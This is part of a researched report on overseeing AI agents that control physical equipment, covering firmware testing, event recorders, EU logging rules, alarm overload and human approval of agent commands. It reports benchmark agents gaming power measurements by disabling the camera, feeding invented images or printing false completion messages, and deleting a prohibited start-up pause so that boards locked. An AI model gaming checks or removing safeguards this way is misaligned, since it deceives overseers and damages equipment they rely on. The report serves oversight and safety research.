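Letting agents read the device's serial output raised the pass rate only from 79.9 to 80.8 percent. The simulated sensors stayed at their resting values, as in the ultraviolet example, and the output often misled the agents. They fixed 7.1 percent of the tasks but broke another 6.1 percent that had worked before. When agents could also change the inputs and inspect the components, the pass rate reached 89.1 percent. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2 percent of the tasks.

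### What an overseer can accept

Pass rates measure an agent's capability, but someone who has to approve its firmware needs to know how often a program that passes the check is faulty. Zhao and colleagues measured this for two checks from earlier research. Among programs accepted because they compiled, 29 to 39 percent failed the hardware tests, as did 25 to 38 percent of those accepted on the basis of messages that the firmware itself printed.

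An agent's own tests may not be much better. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five control tasks, with three repetitions in each of four feedback settings, for 420 runs. The firmware ran on a simulated chip connected to a simulated process.

The easiest task was to control the level in a tank. The controller had to start the pump when the level fell below 30, stop it above 80 and leave it as it was in between. It also had to switch the pump off if no valid reading arrived for more than a second. An agent could easily test the two thresholds, see both tests pass and submit firmware that mishandled levels between them or missing readings. García-Carrasco and colleagues call this a "false green", after the colour that marks a passed test. They caught such mistakes with tests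 that the agent couldn't read.

Adding up the seven models' results gives 105 runs for each setting:

| Setting | Runs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| One submission, no tools for testing | 37 of 105 |
| One submission, agent writes and runs its own tests | 39 of 105 |
| Several submissions, hidden tests return only pass or fail | 48 of 105 |
| Several submissions, hidden tests return details | 56 of 105 |

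Being able to write and run tests therefore helped very little, while the verdict of an independent test helped noticeably, though part of that gain may come from the additional submissions. Models that ran more tests did not necessarily do better. One small model ran its own tests an average of 38 times per run and passed 2 of 15 runs, while GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, ran its own fewer than three times per run and passed 14 of 15. The models in this study are older than the best ones in LoopHIL and EmbedGym, and newer models may well write better tests.

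Passing a test can be weaker evidence that firmware is correct when the agent has used feedback from that test to revise it. In the last two settings, an agent could keep revising until it passed the same hidden tests that decided its grade. Firmware that passes on the twentieth try may be correct, or it may only fit those tests. EmbedGym avoids this problem by letting agents choose their own inputs during development and grading the finished program on inputs they have never seen.

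Agents sometimes overlook faults that appear in their own test results. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 programs that still failed when the agent had full access to the simulated hardware. In 43 percent of them, the agent's own test output showed the fault and the agent missed it. In another 35 percent, the agent had tried only normal inputs.

*Embedded Arena* provides the most direct evidence that an agent may satisfy a measurement without doing the job. To reduce power consumption, agents switched off the camera, fed the detector invented images or programmed the device to print that it had finished. The power readings were accurate each time, but the device was not doing the intended work. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare the device's output with the firmware and reject such attempts. They checked its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

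Agents in the same study also removed a safeguard. The original firmware waited two seconds after start-up before entering deep sleep, because without the pause the chip could lock its debug port. The prompt forbade removing the pause, but agents deleted it to save power, and the board locked until a person reset it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. On a pump, the same change would lock the port that an overseer might have used to find the cause.

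Independent checking takes human time. Li and colleagues spent about 100 hours validating firmware on real boards. They ran each of the 378 combinations five times, for a total of 1,890 programs at about three minutes each. At that rate, a company that relies on people to watch every board will soon have a backlog. Automated benches and simulators can reduce it, but someone has to check that their results are correct.

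### What a passed test cannot promise

According to *Simulation Credibility Assessment Methodology with FPGA-based Hardware-in-the-loop Platform* (2019), a HIL bench can in theory reproduce any situation if engineers model every necessary element. To do that, they have to know which elements are necessary. The water in the simulated tank has a flat surface, but water flowing into a real tank makes waves, and the gauge reading may cross the stop level several times in a few seconds. Firmware that works on the bench could then switch the relay on and off until the relay wears out.

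Zhao and colleagues checked their simulator by loading 60 programs onto real boards. The results matched for 59, including all 30 that had passed. That is a good result for a simulator, but 30 successes out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

Tests on real hardware can also be misleading. In the one case where the simulator and the real board disagreed, a program read only two of a compass sensor's three axes. The program failed in the simulator, which followed the manufacturer's datasheet and stopped updating the sensor until all three axes had been read. It seemed to work on the real board because that board had a compatible copy of the sensor without this restriction. An engineer who had tested only on the real board would have approved firmware that failed with the original part.

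García-Carrasco and colleagues say that simulation does not replace tests on real devices. The firmware in their benchmark exchanges text messages instead of electrical signals with the simulated process, so the benchmark can't reveal a wrong voltage or a badly configured pin.

Rare conditions are hard to test even on a perfect bench. If a fault occurs once in a thousand stops, 1,000 test stops have a 37 percent chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 stops. A real controller runs only in real time, so at five minutes per stop the test would last more than ten days. Injecting the fault is much quicker, but it works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

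Some faults also take time to appear. Suppose the pump's firmware counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. The count returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days, and a badly written timer may then fail to stop the pump. A week of tests would not reveal this fault, but an engineer who suspects it can start the counter just below its limit and see the result within seconds.

A passed test is stronger evidence about firmware than about an agent that sends commands. Firmware stays the same after the test, and attestation can confirm that the pump is running the tested version. An agent makes new decisions in every session, so even many good sessions are only a sample of its behaviour. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 70 to 99 percent for the pass rate. Changing the model or prompt, or adding a tool, makes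 the earlier sample less relevant. Dubey, for example, found that a monitor stopped working after a change of model.

Agents can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models discounted evidence that they were acting on real systems during tests, and that its pre-release testing had not anticipated this. The company says that designing evaluations that represent how an AI system will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

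A good test bench looks just like the real pump to the agent, which sends the same commands through the same gateway and receives the same kinds of readings. Engineers can move in stages from the simulated tank to a real one under close supervision, as official guidance advises. But an agent that has handled hundreds of simulated floods on the bench might mistake the first real one for another test.

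## Event records and the rules that require them

If the tank does overflow, someone has to work out why, perhaps weeks later and after a technician has dried out the pump room and restarted the controller. An event record preserves the data for that investigation. Much of it comes from sources an overseer may already use, such as the gateway's log and a separate level gauge, but the data have to survive the accident, and investigators have to be able to combine them afterwards.

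### What an investigator needs

Suppose investigators want to know why the water kept rising after the agent's stop command at 14:02:10. They need the command the gateway sent and the controller's reply. They also need the agent's inputs, such as the water level it had read and the instructions it was following, because a command sensible at one water level can be a mistake at another. To find out what the pump did, they need readings from the separate gauge and from a current sensor on the motor's cable.

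The record should also identify the software in use at 14:02:10, including the model, its prompt, the gateway's limits and the controller's firmware. If an agent has flashed new firmware since the flood, testing it may reveal nothing about the old version.

Investigators can combine these data only if the clocks agree. A cheap quartz clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, which is 1.7 seconds a day or 52 seconds in a 30-day month. If the controller's clock had fallen 52 seconds behind, the stop command would appear in its log at 14:01:18, almost a minute before the agent sent it. An investigator might wrongly conclude that somebody had stopped the pump from the local panel.

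The gateway can measure the error by exchanging a message with the controller. The gateway notes when it sends the message (t1) and receives the reply (t4). The controller notes, by its own clock, when it receives the message (t2) and replies (t3). Then

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) ÷ 2

With t1 = 100.000 seconds, t2 = 48.020, t3 = 48.030 and t4 = 100.050, the offset is −52.000 seconds, so the controller's clock is 52 seconds behind. The two messages spent a total of 0.040 seconds in transit, so the estimate is off by at most 0.020 seconds. If a device has no clock, investigators can still establish at least the order of events if the gateway numbers its commands and the device logs the numbers.

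Storage outside the controller is cheap. An entry with the time, commanded speed, reply, water level and motor current takes about 32 bytes. Recording one every second produces 2.8 megabytes a day, so a 16-gigabyte memory card would take more than 15 years to fill. But a card on the pump room floor would be under water after the flood, so the recorder belongs higher up or in another building.

A recorder with less memory has to overwrite old data, so it needs a trigger for saving the data that matters. Recorders in cars typically use a sudden change in speed. An overflowing tank produces no jolt, so its recorder could instead save the previous ten minutes whenever the water rises 100 millimetres above its normal height.

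The agent may add entries to the record but must not be able to change or delete them. A hash chain can't restore missing entries, so investigators also need a second copy on a machine that the agent doesn't administer.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Airliners carry the best-known event recorders. A flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of data on the aircraft's movements, controls and engines, and a second recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. Their housings have to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Investigators can still lose data if a recorder keeps running after an incident. In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines aircraft landed safely after a panel blew out. Its cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the event.

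Event data recorders in cars usually keep only a few seconds of data from around a crash, including the car's speed and whether the driver braked. They record little about the reasons for a decision. That was a smaller problem when a human made all the decisions and investigators could question the driver.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka regard this as essential for holding people accountable for what robots do.

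The internal states are the hardest part to specify. A robot that follows written rules can record which rule it applied, but a vision-language-action model has no such rules, and storing its internal numbers would not give investigators a readable reason for its actions. Investigators could still use the sensor data to see what information the robot had when it moved.

### What the recordings established in Tempe

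On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

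Uber gave the investigators data from about 39 minutes on public roads. The data included the system's classification and predicted path for each object, and the car's planned and actual movements. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
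| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New classification: vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New classification: bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
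| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The recordings showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian. The system tracked her for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object and never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

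They also explained why the car didn't brake hard. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the system waited for a second after recognising an emergency, without warning the operator. After that, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

The system slowed the car from 44.8 to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds for a right turn at the next junction. Data on the car's speed alone could have misled the investigators into thinking it was reacting to the pedestrian. They could tell the difference because Uber had recorded the system's plans as well as its actions.

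The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The crash is similar to the overflowing tank, where the controller's reply also contains no error. A system may fail as a whole even when each component works as intended.

Separate records were particularly useful for checking the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag events, moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. A camera facing the driver's seat showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The phone was outside the camera's view, so no single record established what she was doing.

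Most of the evidence came from Uber, the company under investigation. The investigators checked it against the car's original Volvo modules, which held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and found that the two sources matched on the car's movements. But the investigators could not use Volvo's modules to confirm how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. The module that records the activity of Volvo's own safety systems did not help either, because Uber's system had switched those systems off.

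The recorded positions and speeds also allowed Volvo to simulate what might have happened with its automatic braking switched on. Across 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

A small communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowdown started before the operator took the wheel. The forward camera did not show the pedestrian until about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the video suggested.

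The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Watching those recordings earlier could have helped prevent the crash.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Nine agencies from seven countries published this advice in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart.

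Owners should list their AI components and anything that depends on them, then log the components' inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If the tank's agent used a technician's account, for example, the log would attribute its commands to the technician.

The agencies also advise owners to define a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup. For the pump, this could mean an approved firmware version, the gateway's limits and a normal water level of 1.5 metres.

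Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose and move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop. The AI should enter the working plant only after that, and be tested further there. Owners should decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional automation or manual control, for example if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. At the tank, a float switch could take over. The agencies want staff to keep practising manual operation so that they remember how to do it when it is needed.

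The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, and recommend a human in the loop wherever the AI could do harm.

This is sensible advice, but its main worked example of monitoring is an easier problem than the tank, because the AI system only reads plant data and recommends maintenance and cannot change anything. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to the plant, whereas an agent that commands a pump needs a way to send commands in. An owner who wants such an agent will have to work out much of the record-keeping alone, including how long to keep logs and how accurate the clocks must be.

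According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and any action under it is voluntary. US agencies have since issued ten further practices for incident readiness, according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*. Nozomi sells monitoring for industrial networks and contributed to the 2025 guidance.

### What binding rules require

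The European Union has two main laws that affect these records. The AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers machines with or without AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended both and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many countries also apply UN regulations to cars.

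| Rule | What the record must cover | How long to keep it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, products covered by Annex I | The same | At least six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, general | Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
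| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines with some autonomy | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI | Requirements reflecting the AI Act, which the European Commission still has to write | To be set | By 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Activation, handovers, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious failures | Depends on national law | January 2021 |

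According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a list of minimum contents, which includes the start and end of each use. An engineer designing a log for a water system has no such list. The six-month minimum comes from other articles. According to the AAI Institute's guide to the Act, this minimum applies to organisations that use the system, and they must also report serious incidents.

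Article 14, on human oversight, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them, detect anomalies and interrupt them, bringing them to a stop in a safe state. The article follows the same timetable as Article 12. For the tank, a stop button that halted only the agent would not be enough, because the pump could keep running.

Whether these duties cover the tank's agent depends on its purpose. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so an agent that stops pumps to prevent floods might well qualify. But the preamble to the 2026 amendment excludes systems intended solely for optimisation, automation or convenience from what counts as a safety function, and it lets the provider determine the intended purpose. A supplier could argue that an agent that fills the tank when electricity is cheap is only an optimiser, even though its mistakes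 could flood the pump room.

If a supplier has already sold one unit of a type and model before the duties start, it can also keep selling identical units without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also means that most of the AI Act's duties will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the Act's articles on logging and oversight. Until it does, manufacturers can't know exactly what the log must contain.

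The European Union's Machinery Regulation is already more specific about software. Under its consolidated text of May 2026, a machine must be able to identify at all times the software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. This evidence would help investigators who suspect that an agent flashed the wrong firmware. The joint guidance recommends distinguishing an agent's actions from a person's, but the regulation doesn't expressly require the evidence to do so.

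Manufacturers must keep the five-year log and the one-year decision data available solely to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That wording gives a pump's owner no right to use these records to investigate a flood, so the owner should have access written into the purchase contract.

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to a rule written for investigators. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. For each event, investigators must be able to identify the software version in use. The data must remain retrievable after a serious crash, and the storage system must protect them against manipulation. The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it, and the United States has not.

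In the Tempe crash, such a record would show that the automated system was on and that the operator took over, but not the system's changing classifications, so it would not have explained the crash by itself. The regulation's original text requires timestamps to be accurate only to within one second either way, so they could not reliably separate the last few events in the Tempe timeline. The regulation mainly helps establish whether the person or the system was driving.

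### Applying the rules to a small device

These duties are easiest to meet for an agent on a server, which has plenty of storage and a network connection. Article 12 doesn't mention independent sensors, so a supplier could plausibly satisfy it with a complete log of the tank agent's commands and replies, even if investigators had no record of the water level.

The rules are harder to meet when the model runs inside the pump controller. If it makes one decision a second and each takes 32 bytes to record, six months of logs take about 500 megabytes. A controller with 1 megabyte of free storage would fill it in less than nine hours. Sending the data elsewhere may not work either. A radio that transmits 5,000 bits a second but is allowed to transmit only 1 percent of the time averages 50 bits a second, and this log needs 256.

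The designer could record only changes in pump speed. At 150 changes a day, six months of entries would fit into 1 megabyte. But investigators would have no readings between changes, when the water rises after a failed stop. A better compromise might be to record every change, plus every reading after an alarm.

The five-year software log needs much less space. An entry with a time, a version number and a 32-byte hash fits in 64 bytes, so monthly updates would take less than 4 kilobytes over five years. Even daily updates by an agent would take only about 117 kilobytes. The greater danger is that the agent will erase the log when it flashes new firmware. The manufacturer can prevent this by keeping the log in separate memory that the flashing tool can't reach.

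The one-year record of safety decisions could be much larger. A safety program that makes 100 decisions a second, each recorded in 16 bytes, would produce about 50 gigabytes a year. A pump with a fixed AI model may not count as "self-evolving", so some manufacturers may argue that this duty doesn't apply to them.

Frequent logging can also wear out a small device's flash memory. Each section may survive about 100,000 erasures. Poorly written firmware that erases and rewrites the same section once a second could reach that limit in 28 hours. Adding entries one after another across a larger area avoids the problem.

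Many small devices also lack a battery to keep their clock running during a power cut. Afterwards, such a device may date new log entries from midnight on 1 January 1970, or leave them undated, until it can get the time from another clock. A rule that requires a log doesn't help much if investigators can't match the log's entries to other records.

An external recorder solves most of these problems, and the EU rules appear to allow one, since their duties apply to the whole machine or AI system, not to a particular chip. The manufacturer could supply the recorder with the pump and keep only the software identification on the controller. For pumps already in service, the new machinery rules generally require none of this, so the owner has to decide whether a memory card and a second gauge are worth buying.

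## What human operators can notice and stop in time

An event record helps explain a flood afterwards, but to prevent one, someone has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and stop the pump before the tank overflows. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on earlier research to explain why people find this difficult.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. So an automatic alarm has to monitor the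 system, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without practice and an operator who hasn't been running the plant doesn't know its current state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank leaked, an agent that pumped harder to keep the level steady would hide the leak until the pump could no longer keep up.

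### Adding up the seconds

A person can prevent the harm only if

measuring + sending + noticing + deciding + acting < time until harm

A pump stuck at full speed causes harm after 100 seconds. The table below allows 11 seconds for measuring, the longest the cumulative-sum detector on the independent gauge took to raise an alarm. With one reading a minute, the alarm can take 60 seconds. The other delays are invented for illustration, except the 3 seconds the pump needs to stop. They include 20 seconds for the operator to walk to a switch that cuts the motor's power, since another stop command would go through the same stuck relay.

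| Stage (seconds) | Operator at the screen | Gauge read once a minute | Operator busy with another alarm | Automatic power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 11 | 60 | 11 | 11 |
| Sending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noticing | 15 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Deciding | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Acting | 23 | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| Total | 81 | 130 | 126 | 16 |

The operator at the screen stops the water 95 millimetres below the rim. The tank would overflow if noticing, deciding and walking each took seven seconds longer. The owner should therefore base this calculation on slow responses, because an operator who takes 81 seconds on average will sometimes take more than 100.

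Some of the delays are easy to shorten. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. A sign next to the screen that says "If water keeps rising after a stop, cut the power at the wall" might reduce the time needed to decide from 30 seconds to 5.

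The owner can also increase the time until harm by installing a smaller pump. A pump with 40 percent of the capacity would take 250 seconds to overflow the tank. The detector would take longer, up to 41 seconds, but the operator would still finish after 111 seconds, more than two minutes before the overflow. A smaller pump is more reliable here than a speed limit in the gateway, which a faulty motor driver could exceed.

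Some machines move too fast for operators to stop them in time, regardless of training or staffing. A robot arm moving at one metre a second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second. An operator who takes one second to react is too late, even with a finger on the stop button and instant measurement and transmission. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

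The tank falls between these cases. A good operator can save it when little else needs attention, but an automatic cut-off, like the simple controller in the Simplex design, is much safer.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a detector checks a tank once a second, and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the detector would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

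The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body, lists a control-room guideline of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering cites standards that say an operator can manage at most 12 an hour in the long run, or 288 a day. Even with no real faults, two of these detectors would exceed the lower figure and four would exceed the higher one.

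Many control rooms were already well over the guideline. The Energy Institute gives averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. Peaks in power reached 350 alarms in ten minutes, against a guideline of 10. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, uses more than ten alarms in ten minutes as its example of an "alarm flood", which an operator can't manage effectively. Seventeen of the tank's detectors would together average slightly more than ten alarms every ten minutes, day and night.

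These limits are rough. According to Chemical Engineering, they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the standards, so they are weaker evidence about human attention than an experiment would be.

Real faults are rare, which makes the problem worse. If the pump stops 20 times a day and the relay sticks once in every thousand stops, the relay will stick about once every 50 days. The detector produces about 4,320 false alarms in that time. An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but would miss the real fault and let the pump room flood.

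False alarms also use up the time budget. The operator in the table needs 45 seconds to notice an alarm and decide what to do. With ten devices, 864 false alarms a day would take 10.8 hours, so a real alarm would often arrive while the operator was busy with a false one.

One remedy is to sound the alarm only after two bad checks in a row, which delays it by just one second. If errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, or about one false alarm every 12 days per device. In practice, errors tend to come in runs, for example when waves disturb the gauge for several seconds, so the improvement would be smaller.

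### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people supervising an AI agent. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

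The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. "Auto mode", a program that assesses each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the program allowed, so using both to check every command would have caught 943.

Testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Boredom is clearly part of the explanation, but even early in a session they missed about five out of six.

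Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the program blocked in this experiment, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Even with these weaknesses, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss easily. The experiment tested whether people caught a dangerous command, so it doesn't tell us how quickly they would notice a stuck pump.

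The automatic check also misses some dangerous actions. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

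Data from real use offer weaker support for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Adding a person to an automated system can reduce its performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system did worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

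### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies already use small teams to support large fleets. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per worker. Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035. The figures may differ because Waymo counts only the workers on duty at one moment, and a service that runs day and night employs several people to fill each position.

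Waymo can manage with so few workers because the workers don't watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a worker a question, and its software can use or reject the answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Its staff can only advise, and a truck that gets no reply is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. In its own letter to Markey, Waymo said that an answer takes seconds on average and that the cars usually resolve their questions before anyone replies. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

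None of this helps to avoid a collision. According to NTSB investigators, a Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour when it braked and hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards. At that speed, a car covers 7.6 metres a second. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. The car would therefore travel more than 2 metres while a picture reached the worker and a command came back, and another 7.6 metres if the worker took a second to react.

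Remote workers can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were on. They were, but the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. There was no crash. The car acted on the wrong answer, although companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

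The public does not know how often remote staff influence a vehicle's driving. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

The number of vehicles per worker matters most when many vehicles need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

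Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how the backlog arose. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day and sent so many requests that replies came late. As a rough illustration, if 1,500 cars sent requests at the same moment and all 70 workers took 30 seconds per answer, the last car would wait about 11 minutes.

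Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so they would need to send staff fewer questions. That should help with the next power cut, but an unfamiliar event could produce another surge. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also notes that some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

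A water company with fifty pumping stations could have the same problem. One faulty firmware update from an agent could set off alarms at every station within minutes, and a control room staffed for an ordinary day could not answer them within 100 seconds.

### Which actions should need approval

Requiring a person to approve every action is attractive because the check comes before any harm. The joint guidance of December 2025 recommends a human in the loop wherever AI could do harm in an industrial plant. An approver may also have information the agent lacks, for example that a technician is working inside a tank.

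Approving every change takes an operator's time and delays the change. If an agent changes the pump speed 150 times a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, one pump needs 50 minutes of somebody's day and ten pumps need more than eight hours. While a request to slow the pump waits 20 seconds for approval, the water can rise 100 millimetres. Vorwerck describes the same problem with software agents in *Running auto mode in production*, where approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

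Approval can also become routine. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to run commands, although most of those commands are probably harmless. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off the requests, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An operator at a waterworks who gets 150 requests a day will be tempted to do the same.

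A common compromise is to require approval only for actions that people can't undo. For the tank, these might include flashing firmware, raising the gateway's limits or emptying the tank into a river. Routine speed changes within fixed limits would go ahead without approval, and so would all stop commands.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference doesn't show that they notice more dangers. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. That is reasonable as an extra check, but in Anthropic's experiment, people missed most of the dangerous commands even in the first requests, before they were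 tired.

Giving approvers better information may help more than sending them fewer requests. A request that reads "set pump 1 to 100 percent" looks the same whether the tank is empty or nearly full. The approval screen should show the water level from the independent gauge and how long the tank would take to overflow. Otherwise the approver is relying on the same command and controller reply as the agent.

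Irreversible actions are also harder to identify than they seem. Starting the pump is easy to undo for the first 100 seconds and impossible after that. The gateway therefore has to check the state of the tank as well as the type of command, which requires a reliable gauge.

### A stop that does not go through the agent

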